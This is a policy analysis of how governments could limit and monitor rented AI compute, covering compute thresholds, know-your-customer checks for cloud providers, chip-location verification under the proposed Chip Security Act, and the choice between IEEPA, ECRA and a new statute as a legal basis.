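The best choice also depends on who can add up the rented compute. A provider can add up everything that one corporate group rents at its own sites if it knows who owns each customer, but it cannot see what the group rents from competitors. If the law makes providers responsible for a group's total across the whole market, they will have to guess or turn customers away. Only a government that receives reports from all providers can calculate that total.

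Providers may also change their networks in response to the rule. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves restricted customers from the compute that serves others. Such separation may be ordinary compliance, but a provider could also disconnect its sites so that the rule counts each one separately. Adding up all the compute a corporate group rents from one provider, whether or not the sites are connected, would remove the incentive to disconnect them. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers aggregation one of the main issues for industry to raise.

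### Over what period

A limit on capacity doesn't account for how long a company rents the chips. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds a limit of 12 million TPP, although the chips can do only about 2.4 × 10^23 operations in that time. A company that rents 700 for two years stays under the limit but can do more than seventy times as many operations, enough to pass the EU threshold.

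One exception in the AI Diffusion Rule allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence. According to JD Supra, recipients had to tell BIS when they reached the maximum, and any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, required advance notice. An annual cap on purchases restricts the growth of a recipient's computing capacity more than its total, because chips that arrive in one year still work in the next.

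Rented chips go back to the provider when the contract ends, so an annual cap suits them better. If the cap follows the calendar year, however, a training run from October to March would draw on two years' allowances. Applying the cap to the previous twelve months on any given day prevents this.

Training thresholds count the total compute used to develop one model, however long that takes. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that the EU's count includes any activity meant to improve a model before release, such as generating synthetic training data or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted.

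A cloud provider usually doesn't know which of a customer's jobs belong to which model, so it needs a simpler measure. Performing 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. A government could require a report whenever a corporate group rents that much from one provider within twelve months, and set the figure lower to allow for 8-bit training and for compute from other providers. A capacity limit would also be useful because it takes effect on the day a contract begins, whereas a count of hours may not reach the reporting level until training is nearly over.

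### Training over distant sites

In ordinary training, the chips exchange their adjustments to the model after every batch of data, so they need very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy for many batches before the sites combine their results, which makes slower connections workable.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training across several clusters from training on computing power contributed by members of a community. They expect these practices to make it easier to divide up compute to avoid a limit, and harder for governments to detect or shut down a training run. They still consider export controls relevant, probably because spreading chips out does not reduce the number a developer needs.

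Companies also connect data centres for ordinary commercial reasons. In October 2026 the cloud company WhiteFibre began selling a service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart and presents them to customers as one cluster. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, links such projects to shortages of power and land and to the difficulty of getting permits for one very large site. A rule that counts linked data centres together should easily cover this service, because the provider built the connection and advertises it.

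A limit is harder to apply to a customer that rents from several unrelated providers and coordinates the training itself over the internet. Each provider sees an ordinary job, and none has linked its data centre to another's. Slower connections would waste some compute, but perhaps not enough to prevent this. If they cut utilisation from 40% to 30%, the customer would need 58 sites instead of 43 to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

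Finding 58 suitable sites and running them as one system without attracting attention would be a serious obstacle, but finding the six needed for 10^25 FLOP would not. A limit on each site therefore protects the American threshold fairly well and the European one poorly, unless someone adds up the customer's rentals from different providers.

### Cheaper training

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that the number of operations needed falls about threefold a year, so a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year.

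A site at the 12 million TPP limit would take 10.6 years to train a model that requires 10^26 FLOP today. After two years of threefold annual gains, the same site could train an equally capable model in about 14 months. If the gains were sixtyfold a year, it could do so in about two months after one year. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which could make these gains faster.

The uncertainty is partly because progress is hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match older ones with less compute, but it had too few starting models of widely different sizes to establish whether the gains depend on scale. A rate of progress that holds for small models may not hold for the largest ones, which matter most for policy.

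*The Closing Window* concludes that as training gets cheaper, governments will have to lower their thresholds to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities, and developers will eventually be able to reach those capabilities on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

Developers are spending more on compute, so a fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many by projecting the world's total AI compute, assuming what share goes to training, and dividing that share among models of different sizes according to past trends. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. They expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP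 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

The forecast is fitted to data from 2017 to 2023 and uses a database of notable models only, so it may miss many smaller ones. It also counts models that their developers might never offer in Europe or the United States. However, Bertuzzi's 2026 report that tens of models would soon pass the EU threshold supports the forecast's general direction.

These two trends require opposite changes to the threshold. A regulator that wants to examine only the most advanced models should raise it as the frontier advances, but one concerned about a particular capability, such as help with designing weapons, should lower it as that capability requires less compute. Legislators need to choose between these aims before they can judge whether a threshold is out of date.

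### Borrowing from finished models

A developer can also save compute by starting from someone else's work. In distillation, it trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models can produce comparable capabilities with much less compute, and that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Fine-tuning a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would then take less than 10^24 FLOP, which 758 H100s could perform in about 39 days.

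The 12 million TPP limit does little to prevent this. The EU's cumulative count works better when one developer carries out every stage, because it includes the compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning. It is harder to apply when a company distils a competitor's model, because the company did not do the original training and may not know how much compute that took.

### Compute for running models

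Training thresholds don't count the compute used for inference, which means running a finished model. Modern models often improve their answers by reasoning for longer or making many attempts, so a developer can replace some training compute with inference. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability might take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 in one that does more work for each answer. None of the training-threshold regimes examined in the paper imposes a duty based on inference.

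Inference also uses a large share of compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference. At that ratio, a training threshold applies to only a fifth of the compute. The paper recommends including inference in any measure of a model's performance.

Counting all of a model's inference compute toward the threshold would be a mistake, because the amount of inference depends largely on how many people use the model. A popular homework assistant could exceed the threshold while a dangerous model with ten users stayed below it. The compute a model uses for one difficult task would be a better guide to its abilities, but a regulator would need the developer's help to measure it.

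A capacity limit avoids this problem because a rented chip counts towards the limit whether it is training a model or running one. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its rule is meant to restrict computing power for both purposes. Inference is therefore a serious gap in the EU, Californian and New York thresholds, but a much smaller one in the remote access rule.

### Whether a threshold is still a useful first filter

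Sara Hooker argues that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changeable. Defenders reply that a threshold does not need to measure risk exactly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes it as an "initial filter" that identifies models that may be dangerous for regulators to examine further. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute an indirect but pragmatic measure, because it is quantifiable and lets governments intervene early.

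This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too many harmless models. An unnecessary evaluation takes some time and money, and the regulator can then release the developer from further duties. It is a much weaker answer for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them. Distillation, inference-time compute and more efficient training all increase the number of such models. Regulators therefore need another way to cover them, such as the European Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities are equivalent.

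### Fixed numbers, revised numbers and customer tests

A fixed number is the easiest limit to apply. A provider can build it into its ordering system, and a company can know before signing a contract whether the rule covers it. But the number can become outdated, and replacing it may take a new statute.

Legislators can instead let an agency revise the number. Biden's order gave that task to the Secretary of Commerce, and California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have given it to a state agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the limits. The European Commission can change its threshold, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. A law would be more reliable if it set a fixed date on which the agency had to either change the number or publish its reasons for keeping it, rather than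 only allowing changes.

Regularly lowering the limit cannot solve the problem indefinitely. If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls to a third each year, a limit of 758 H100s would have to fall to about 84 within two years to restrict the same capability. Ten or eleven ordinary servers hold that many chips, so the rule would begin to affect small companies and university laboratories.

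Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 models each year through 2028. This would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but applying the threshold requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers may keep secret. The threshold would also rise as the largest run grows, so a new model as capable as last year's best might fall below it without being any safer.

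A test based on the customer goes out of date more slowly, because it does not depend on how much compute a dangerous model needs. US controls on chip sales already work largely this way. A company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips even if it wants only a few. Such a test suits a policy aimed at particular countries or companies, but it cannot replace the EU threshold, which is meant to apply to any developer whose model poses a systemic risk.

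Most current rules combine a numerical threshold with a characteristic of the company. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with high revenue, and the remote access rule depends on both capacity and the location of the ultimate parent. For rented compute, the best combination is probably a low capacity limit for the corporate groups a government wants to restrict and a higher reporting threshold, measured in chip-hours, for everyone else. BIS could then lower the capacity limit as training takes less compute, without adding duties for other customers. But the capacity limit would work only if providers could tell which corporate group was behind each account.

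## Checking customers and detecting violations

A provider that has to apply one limit to a whole corporate group must first find out which group each customer belongs to. Laws against money laundering have long required banks to make similar checks, and early proposals for cloud computing borrowed this approach. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that US providers run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on any customer renting enough compute to train a frontier model. At the time, US law did not require providers to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

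Egan and Heim would have required a licence only for customers on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, and did not want to shut out Chinese customers in general. They hoped the checks would show officials whether wider restrictions were worthwhile. The remote access rule goes much further, but providers need the same procedures to comply with it.

### A KYC scheme step by step

Egan and Heim suggested setting the scheme's threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4. Providers bill by the hour, so they can keep a running total of each customer's use and begin the checks before the customer crosses the threshold. Few large customers would surprise providers, because anyone who wants thousands of chips usually has to reserve them and negotiate with sales staff.

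*Identifying the customer.* The provider collects proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number and the names of directors, and checks them against government registers. It also identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. The US Treasury's definition covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership. That definition works better for detecting money laundering than for enforcing chip controls, since a large listed company may have no shareholder with that large a stake. A provider applying the remote access rule also has to find out where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered.

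*Assessing the intended use.* The customer describes in general terms what it wants the compute for, and says whether it will rent any of it to others. The second answer matters because some users get access through an intermediary, as Shenzhen University did with an Amazon account. The provider then looks for warning signs, such as unclear funding, directors with ties to a country of concern, large flows of data to that country, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. Some of these signs are easy to avoid. For example, the engineers who reportedly flew to Malaysia with their data on hard drives would have produced little suspicious traffic.

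The provider checks whether the customer's contracts grow beyond the stated project and whether the customer uses the chips as it said it would. A company that said it was running a chatbot but keeps every chip busy day and night on one job would have to explain why.

*Reporting.* The provider tells the government about customers that match a high-risk profile, and keeps records of the compute it supplied or refused. Investigators can consult these records after an incident, even if nobody read them earlier.

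Cloud providers already close accounts for fraud and unpaid bills, so they have the technical means to suspend or refuse service to customers who violate compute limits. They can also take smaller steps, such as reducing the number of chips a customer can use or stopping one job while they investigate. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a wrongly suspended customer with 10,000 chips would lose $480,000 of compute a day. A law should therefore state who can order a suspension, on what evidence, and how quickly the customer can appeal.

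### What a provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) examined which of these checks were technically possible. They read providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The table lists the main kinds of information they found.

| Information | What it reveals | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
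| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer appears to be | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the machines are working together, and how hard | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Activity inside each chip | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Partly, at a similar cost, and only some providers collect it |
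| Code, training data and the model | What the customer is building | Providers do not normally inspect these |

A provider can roughly estimate a customer's compute from billing records, which give the chip-hours. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilisation performs about 10^25 operations, enough to reach the EU's training threshold if it uses them all on one model. The provider can't tell from the bill whether the customer trained one model or several, so the estimate is an upper limit for any single model.

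A provider can try to recognise the type of job a customer is running. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between machines and little traffic to the internet. Running a finished model for the public looks different because demand rises and falls and answers constantly go out to users.

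Researchers have tested this kind of recognition on data from more than 3,000 jobs on a research cluster at MIT. Their software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Other researchers got similar results for general scientific computing using only the electricity the machines drew. But the MIT researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

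Software that is 95% accurate would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are reportable training runs. Software that is wrong 5% of the time would flag 19 of the 20, but it would also flag 49 of the other 980, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend combining the software with a declaration from the customer and a follow-up investigation when the result is uncertain.

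Training has also become harder to recognise. Developers now spend more compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. During those attempts, the chips do much the same work as when the model answers the public.

A provider also cannot confirm which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a required safety test, without reading the customer's files. Confidential computing might eventually help. It uses a protected area of the chip to prove one fact about a job to an outsider while keeping the rest secret. But Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated this use in commercial conditions. The technology also lets a customer hide its work from the provider.

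These gaps are much more serious for a training threshold than for a capacity limit. To apply the 12 million TPP limit, a provider needs to know how many chips it is supplying and to which corporate group, but not what the chips are doing.

### Work divided among several providers

Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. A developer could rent that many from three providers in turn, for 30 days each, and move the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would count only a third of the total. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also look at the rate of computing, since each of the three would see a cluster large enough to pass the threshold if the customer kept it for 90 days.

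That method fails if the developer rents a third of the chips from each of three providers at the same time. The rate at each site is then a third as high, and each provider sees an unremarkable job. Providers already meter traffic to outside data centres, and heavy traffic might reveal the arrangement. But many innocent customers also move large amounts of data, and providers can't see one another's billing records.

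Providers could compare their customer lists. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both lists without revealing the others. It would miss a developer that used a different subsidiary at each provider, unless all the providers had first identified the ultimate parent company and recorded it the same way.

Competitors that exchange information about customers also risk breaking antitrust law. US authorities have said that companies may share information about cybersecurity threats, and Egan and Heim hoped for similar guidance on compute, or statutory protection. The risk would be smaller if each provider reported only to the government, which could add up the figures without revealing them to competitors.

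The reporting level then determines how easily a developer can stay hidden. If providers report only customers that reach 10^26 FLOP, a three-way split produces no reports. If they report at 10^25, a developer needs more than ten providers to reach 10^26 unnoticed. After the US government required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, some people split their money into smaller deposits to avoid the reports, and Congress eventually made this a crime. A compute law could likewise prohibit splitting a training run to avoid a report.

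Congress has considered a weaker form of reporting. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill could encourage providers to report customers they already suspect, but it would do little about training runs split among several providers, because a provider whose share of the work looks ordinary would have no reason to suspect the customer.

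### The KYC condition in the January 2026 chip rule

KYC checks are already a condition of the case-by-case review that the US government has offered since 15 January 2026 for some chip sales to China and Macau. The review covers Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. To qualify, the exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and submit it to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The procedures must prevent remote access by military and intelligence users, weapons programmes and blacklisted companies.

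The exporter must also list every intended remote user that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify two promises about the models trained on them. The first is that the buyer and its customers will not transfer the trained weights, the numbers that make up the model, to anyone not named in the application without BIS's permission. The second is that they will not give prohibited parties remote access to the models they train.

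Most chip controls have no such conditions on models. But someone can copy a model's weights onto a hard drive, and BIS would have no obvious way to notice. The rule also sets no minimum standard for the KYC procedures. BIS receives a description and says it will routinely confirm the relevant facts, but the data centres are in China, where US officials need the Chinese government's consent to inspect anything.

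The rule is therefore better at creating liability than at detecting violations. If an exporter submits a false list, BIS can use it against the exporter, but an honest exporter may still have no way of knowing that a data centre in China let in an extra customer two years after the sale.

### Checking where the chips are

KYC checks depend on providers' cooperation. When a provider doesn't cooperate, a government needs its own evidence, beginning with whether the chips are where the exporter said they would be. BIS can send inspectors, as it did to Megaspeed's site in Malaysia in 2024, but an inspection shows only what was in the building that day. In one smuggling case, the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers at a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines, according to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Inspectors therefore need to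 turn the machines on and read the chips' own identification numbers.

The Chip Security Act would make such checks routine for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, which gave the bill new urgency (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

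On 8 December 2026 the House published a text of the annual defence bill that included the Act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that on 9 December the text was still due to go to the House Rules Committee and then to final votes in both chambers.

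The bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, had offered a version for the defence bill in June, and negotiators may have changed details since. That version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The department could choose among several kinds and vary them by country. The options include periodic on-site audits and regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by a US company that controls them or by another organisation the department trusts.

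A third mechanism measures a chip's location by having a server at a known place send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server there. Slow networks can only make a chip look farther away than it is. To fake a short distance, a smuggler would have to make another device answer in the chip's place, so the reply needs a secret key that is hard to extract from the chip.

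The industry disagrees about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

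Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia's products make it believable. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and might show which country a chip is in (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026)). But a tool for willing customers is much easier to build than one that withstands smugglers, so the association's word "untested" is fairer than "infeasible".

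The June text leaves Commerce with limited powers. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, which could shut a chip off anywhere, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It also does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Chips in the United States are exempt. Commerce may keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user but doesn't have to.

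That optional register is the part most relevant to renting. A location check can reveal that a chip has moved from Johor to Shanghai, but not that a company in Shanghai is renting a chip in Johor. If a register of users were compulsory, officials could compare providers' reports with a list of the chips each provider holds, and ask about any chips not matched to a reported customer.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also wants the register to be compulsory. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, was commenting on the March version, but two other problems raised in the paper remain in the June text. The audits are "periodic", so a company might know when to expect one and move the evidence first. The deadlines are also long. Under the later versions, Commerce has a year to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill of May 2025, and stronger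 ones might take about four years.

Commerce could act before the one-year deadline. The regulations could easily correct the vagueness about audits by requiring some visits at short notice. Such visits to foreign data centres need either the host government's agreement or a condition in the export licence that lets inspectors in.

### Penalties and enforcement capacity

Under Huizenga's text, a violation is a breach of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the main US export-control statute. A wilful violation of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The civil penalty on a $100 million rental contract could therefore be as high as $200 million, which is enough to matter to any provider that US authorities can reach. For a foreign provider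 with no American assets, losing its supply of chips is a greater threat than these penalties.

High maximum penalties achieve little if nobody expects to pay them. According to Egan and Heim, American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, while regulators were not enforcing them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. But customers also became more evasive, so better enforcement against banks made the remaining offenders harder to find.

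Egan and Heim give some idea of what enforcement costs in finance. The president's budget for 2024 included $229 million for the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, including funding for 350 staff. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022, nearly 180 times as much. These institutions do most of the work of detecting violations, and the regulator's main job is to make sure they do it.

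In fiscal year 2024, BIS had about $191 million for all its export controls, including those on chips. It now also has to supervise remote access in data centres around the world, and if the Chip Security Act passes, its parent department will have to run a system for tracking exported chips. In the Megaspeed case, about two years passed between the BIS inspection in Malaysia and the company's blacklisting, which suggests how slow this work can be.

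A regulator with limited staff can inspect the largest providers and check a random sample of the rest. Egan and Heim also suggest rewarding employees who report violations. An engineer who sets up a cluster usually knows who is using it, even if the contract names someone else. Tips can work in this field, since Singapore's earlier server fraud case began with an anonymous one.

### Costs, privacy and lost customers

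The best test of the objections to KYC is a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have made US cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, asked the department to withdraw it. (The coalition also doubted that the department had the legal authority.)

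The coalition's main complaint was about cost. Commerce had estimated that each customer check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 and between 31 and 210 days on each KYC review. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells KYC software to banks, and a bank's review of a corporate client is more thorough than most cloud accounts would need. Even so, 20 minutes is not enough to establish who ultimately owns a foreign company that is trying to hide its ownership.

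The two estimates matter much less if the checks cover only large customers. The roughly 7 million H100-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP would cost $14 million at $2 an hour, and a $4,500 review would add about 0.03% to that bill. But if a customer pays $10 a month to host a website, even a $39 check would use up nearly four months of the provider's revenue from that customer.

The coalition's privacy objection also depends on scope. A provider can't know that a customer is foreign until it has checked, so a duty to verify foreigners in practice means collecting identity documents from everyone. The proposal defined cloud services so loosely that the coalition thought it might cover blogging platforms. A compute threshold avoids most of this, which is why Heim and colleagues limited their scheme to frontier AI. Because a company could open many small accounts, providers would still need automatic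 checks for accounts that share payment details or work on the same job, but they already look for such links to prevent fraud.

Large customers want privacy for a different reason, to protect trade secrets. Even records of power use and network traffic might reveal something about how a company trains its models. Egan and Heim reply that a provider can start with the type of cluster, how the chips are connected and the chip-hours, which it knows from the order. It could then reserve closer monitoring for customers whose use doesn't match their description.

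It is less clear that KYC checks would catch the right people. In September 2023 a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications concluded that verifying foreign customers' identities "would be unlikely to decrease" malicious use of American infrastructure and might cause friction with allies. The committee was considering hackers, who need only a few servers and can use a stolen identity. A company training a frontier model needs thousands of chips for months, so a provider has more time and reason to investigate it. But the company can also afford lawyers, subsidiaries and a plausible intermediary. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers may have to commission intelligence reports on such customers, as banks sometimes do.

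Customers might also leave American providers for ones that check them less closely. Egan and Heim accept that this could happen if the United States acted alone, and recommend working with other countries that host many data centres. The risk is greatest with ordinary customers, who have many alternatives. It is smallest with those that need thousands of the newest Nvidia chips, because the US government can require foreign providers to carry out the same checks as a condition of buying those chips.

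As a cheaper alternative, the coalition asked that providers be allowed to rely on a customer's own statement about whether it was training a reportable model. A customer determined to evade the rule would lie, but providers could compare the statement with their billing records, and a false signed statement would give prosecutors a simpler case than proving what the chips had computed.

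## Choosing a legal basis: emergency powers, export-control law or a new statute

Customer checks and compute limits bind a provider only if a law gives the government power to impose them. In the United States, that law could be the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) or a new statute on remote access. IEEPA covers rental contracts most directly, but it binds mainly American companies. ECRA applies to American chips even when foreign companies own them, but Congress wrote it to control the movement of items, not remote access to them. A new statute could combine IEEPA's coverage of rentals with ECRA's reach over foreign-owned chips, but Congress would have to pass it.

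| | IEEPA | ECRA | New statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Control of almost any transaction with a foreign interest, including services | Control of exports and transfers of goods, software and technology | Whatever Congress writes |
| Fastest use | A presidential order, the same day | A letter to one company, the same day | Usually months or years |
| Record on cloud compute | First order in January 2021, and still no binding rule | Remote access rule in force four days after BIS released it | The House first passed a bill in September 2024, and it is not yet law |
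| How it can be undone | The president revokes the order or lets the emergency lapse, or a court strikes it down | BIS suspends or withdraws the rule | Congress passes another statute, or the agency leaves its power unused |

### How an emergency power works

IEEPA, passed in 1977, is the legal basis for most US economic sanctions. To use it, a president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" wholly or largely from abroad. The declaration needs only the president's signature, and courts have been very reluctant to question whether the threat is real.

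The president then issues an executive order specifying which transactions the government will control. IEEPA lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. It also lets the government demand records and reports about those dealings, which would suit a rule on customer identification.

Some orders prohibit a transaction outright and take effect at once. Others instruct a department to write a regulation that specifies who must comply, what they must record and what happens if they don't, and writing it can take years.

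The emergency ends after twelve months unless, in the 90 days before the anniversary, the president publishes a notice continuing it. Presidents routinely renew emergencies, and the oldest still running, over Iran, dates from November 1979. Congress can end an emergency sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both chambers.

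A contract to rent chips to a foreign company is a transaction with a foreign interest, so IEEPA covers the sale of computing time whether or not it counts as an export. In June 2024, as part of its sanctions on Russia, the Treasury prohibited Americans from supplying Russian customers with several IT services, including cloud-based services for business-management and design software. A president could follow this precedent to prohibit the rental of AI chips to companies with a Chinese parent.

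Such an order would bind American cloud providers wherever they operate, but not a Malaysian company that bought its chips years ago and has no American owners, staff or assets. The president could threaten to blacklist that company, which would be serious for any business that needs dollars or more chips. But because most of the computing power that Chinese customers rent is outside the United States, a rule limited to American providers would not cover the whole market.

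IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", an exemption Congress added to protect the exchange of books, films and news. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok partly because of this exemption. A provider could argue that a trained model is informational material too. The argument would be much weaker for the chips and computing time used to train it.

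The US government has already used emergency powers to set a compute threshold. In August 2023 President Biden declared an emergency over the progress of countries of concern in sensitive technologies, and the Treasury used it to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies. One of the prohibitions covers systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The rule took effect in January 2025, nearly seventeen months after the order, and Congress wrote a version of it into statute in December 2025. A president could use the same emergency to control cloud rental, and it fits that purpose better than the emergency the government chose.

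### The cloud orders of 2021 and 2023

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. The order targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers under false names, used them for attacks and dropped them before investigators could trace anyone. It relied on an emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in April 2015, so Trump did not need to declare a new one.

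The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also authorised Commerce to restrict accounts held by particular foreigners, or by anyone in a country with many offenders. The Biden administration kept the order, but Commerce did not ask for preliminary comments until September 2021 and then published no proposal for more than two years.

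Executive Order 14110, Biden's general order on AI of October 2023, added a second duty. Providers would have to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce chose its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in a single data centre whose networked machines could perform 10^20 operations a second.

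That second condition was very hard to meet. At 16-bit precision, 10^20 operations a second is the theoretical top speed of about 101,000 H100s. A customer with 50,000 H100s could reach 10^26 operations in about two months at 40% utilisation, and no provider would have had to report it. A customer could also have avoided the condition by dividing the work between two buildings.

Commerce published its proposal on 29 January 2024, three years after the first order. Each provider would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers and collecting their names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had to certify their compliance every year and report large training runs within 15 days.

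The reporting duty had an awkward legal basis because the emergency concerned hacking, and training a large language model is not hacking. Commerce could answer that such a model might later help hackers, but that reasoning would cover almost any powerful computer program. Customer identification was much more closely related to the emergency, since the original problem was hackers using false names.

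President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the specific mandate for the reporting duty. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so Commerce can still require customer identification as long as presidents keep renewing the cyber emergency. But Commerce has not issued a final rule, so nearly six years after the 2021 order, no cloud provider has to check a customer's identity under it.

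Under IEEPA, a president could cut off one group of customers in a day, because the order itself can impose the prohibition. The process is slower when the order directs an agency to design a new compliance system. Requiring every provider to collect new information, for example, would take longer under any statute.

### What the tariff ruling means for cloud controls

On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise a president to impose tariffs. The administration had relied on the statute's power to "regulate" importation. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, held that this did not include a power to tax. The Constitution gives taxation to Congress, and IEEPA's long list of powers does not mention tariffs or duties.

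The ruling doesn't prevent a president from using IEEPA to block a cloud contract. The statute lists prohibiting transactions among the president's powers, and presidents have used it to do so for decades. Its text also supports a duty to keep records about foreign customers or to report them.

By contrast, if the government let providers rent chips to Chinese companies in return for a percentage of the price, and relied on IEEPA to charge that fee, the fee would face the same objection as the tariffs imposed under IEEPA. It might also breach the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

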